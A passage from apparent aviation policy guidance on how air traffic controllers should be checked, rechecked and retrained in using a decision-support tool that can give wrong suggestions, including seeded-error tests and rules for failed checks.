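A pass should expire on a fixed date, which could coincide with the existing competence assessment. It should also expire after a new version of the tool requires controllers to do something differently, or after a long absence. A version of EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence* that applied until August 2024 similarly required student controllers who had not used their licence for more than a year to be assessed before continuing their unit training. For a tool that changes every few months, a one-year limit is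 probably too long.

Operators who move to another unit should have to pass the check again, even if the tool is the same. Some organisations have proposed licensing air traffic controllers for a system rather than for a sector. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *System-Based ATCO Licensing* (2024) objects that these controllers would know less about local procedures. Operators often use that knowledge to recognise a wrong output.

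IFATCA's policy is that the yearly refresher course should not affect a controller's validation. A provider that follows this policy would use seeded errors in the refresher only for practice and hold the formal check separately. This takes more time, but controllers may be more willing to admit confusion when their licence is not at stake.

A controller who fails the check on a tool may still be able to work safely without it. If the unit can run the position manually, she can keep working with the tool switched off while she retrains. If the procedures or traffic levels depend on the tool, she should not work that position alone. The licensing regulation already allows a provider to declare a controller provisionally unable to work when it doubts that she can work safely, and it requires objective and non-discriminatory procedures for doing so.

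Retraining should address the cause recorded in the assessor's report, and the retest should use different seeded errors. How much of the test to repeat could follow the rules for pilots' type-rating checks, where a pilot who fails one section retakes that section and a pilot who fails more than one repeats the whole check.

If many controllers miss the same error, the unit should examine the tool and the course before it retrains anyone. Suppose 12 of 40 controllers accept a suggestion based on an outdated speed. Displaying the speed used for each suggestion would help all 40, not just the 12 who would otherwise return to the simulator.
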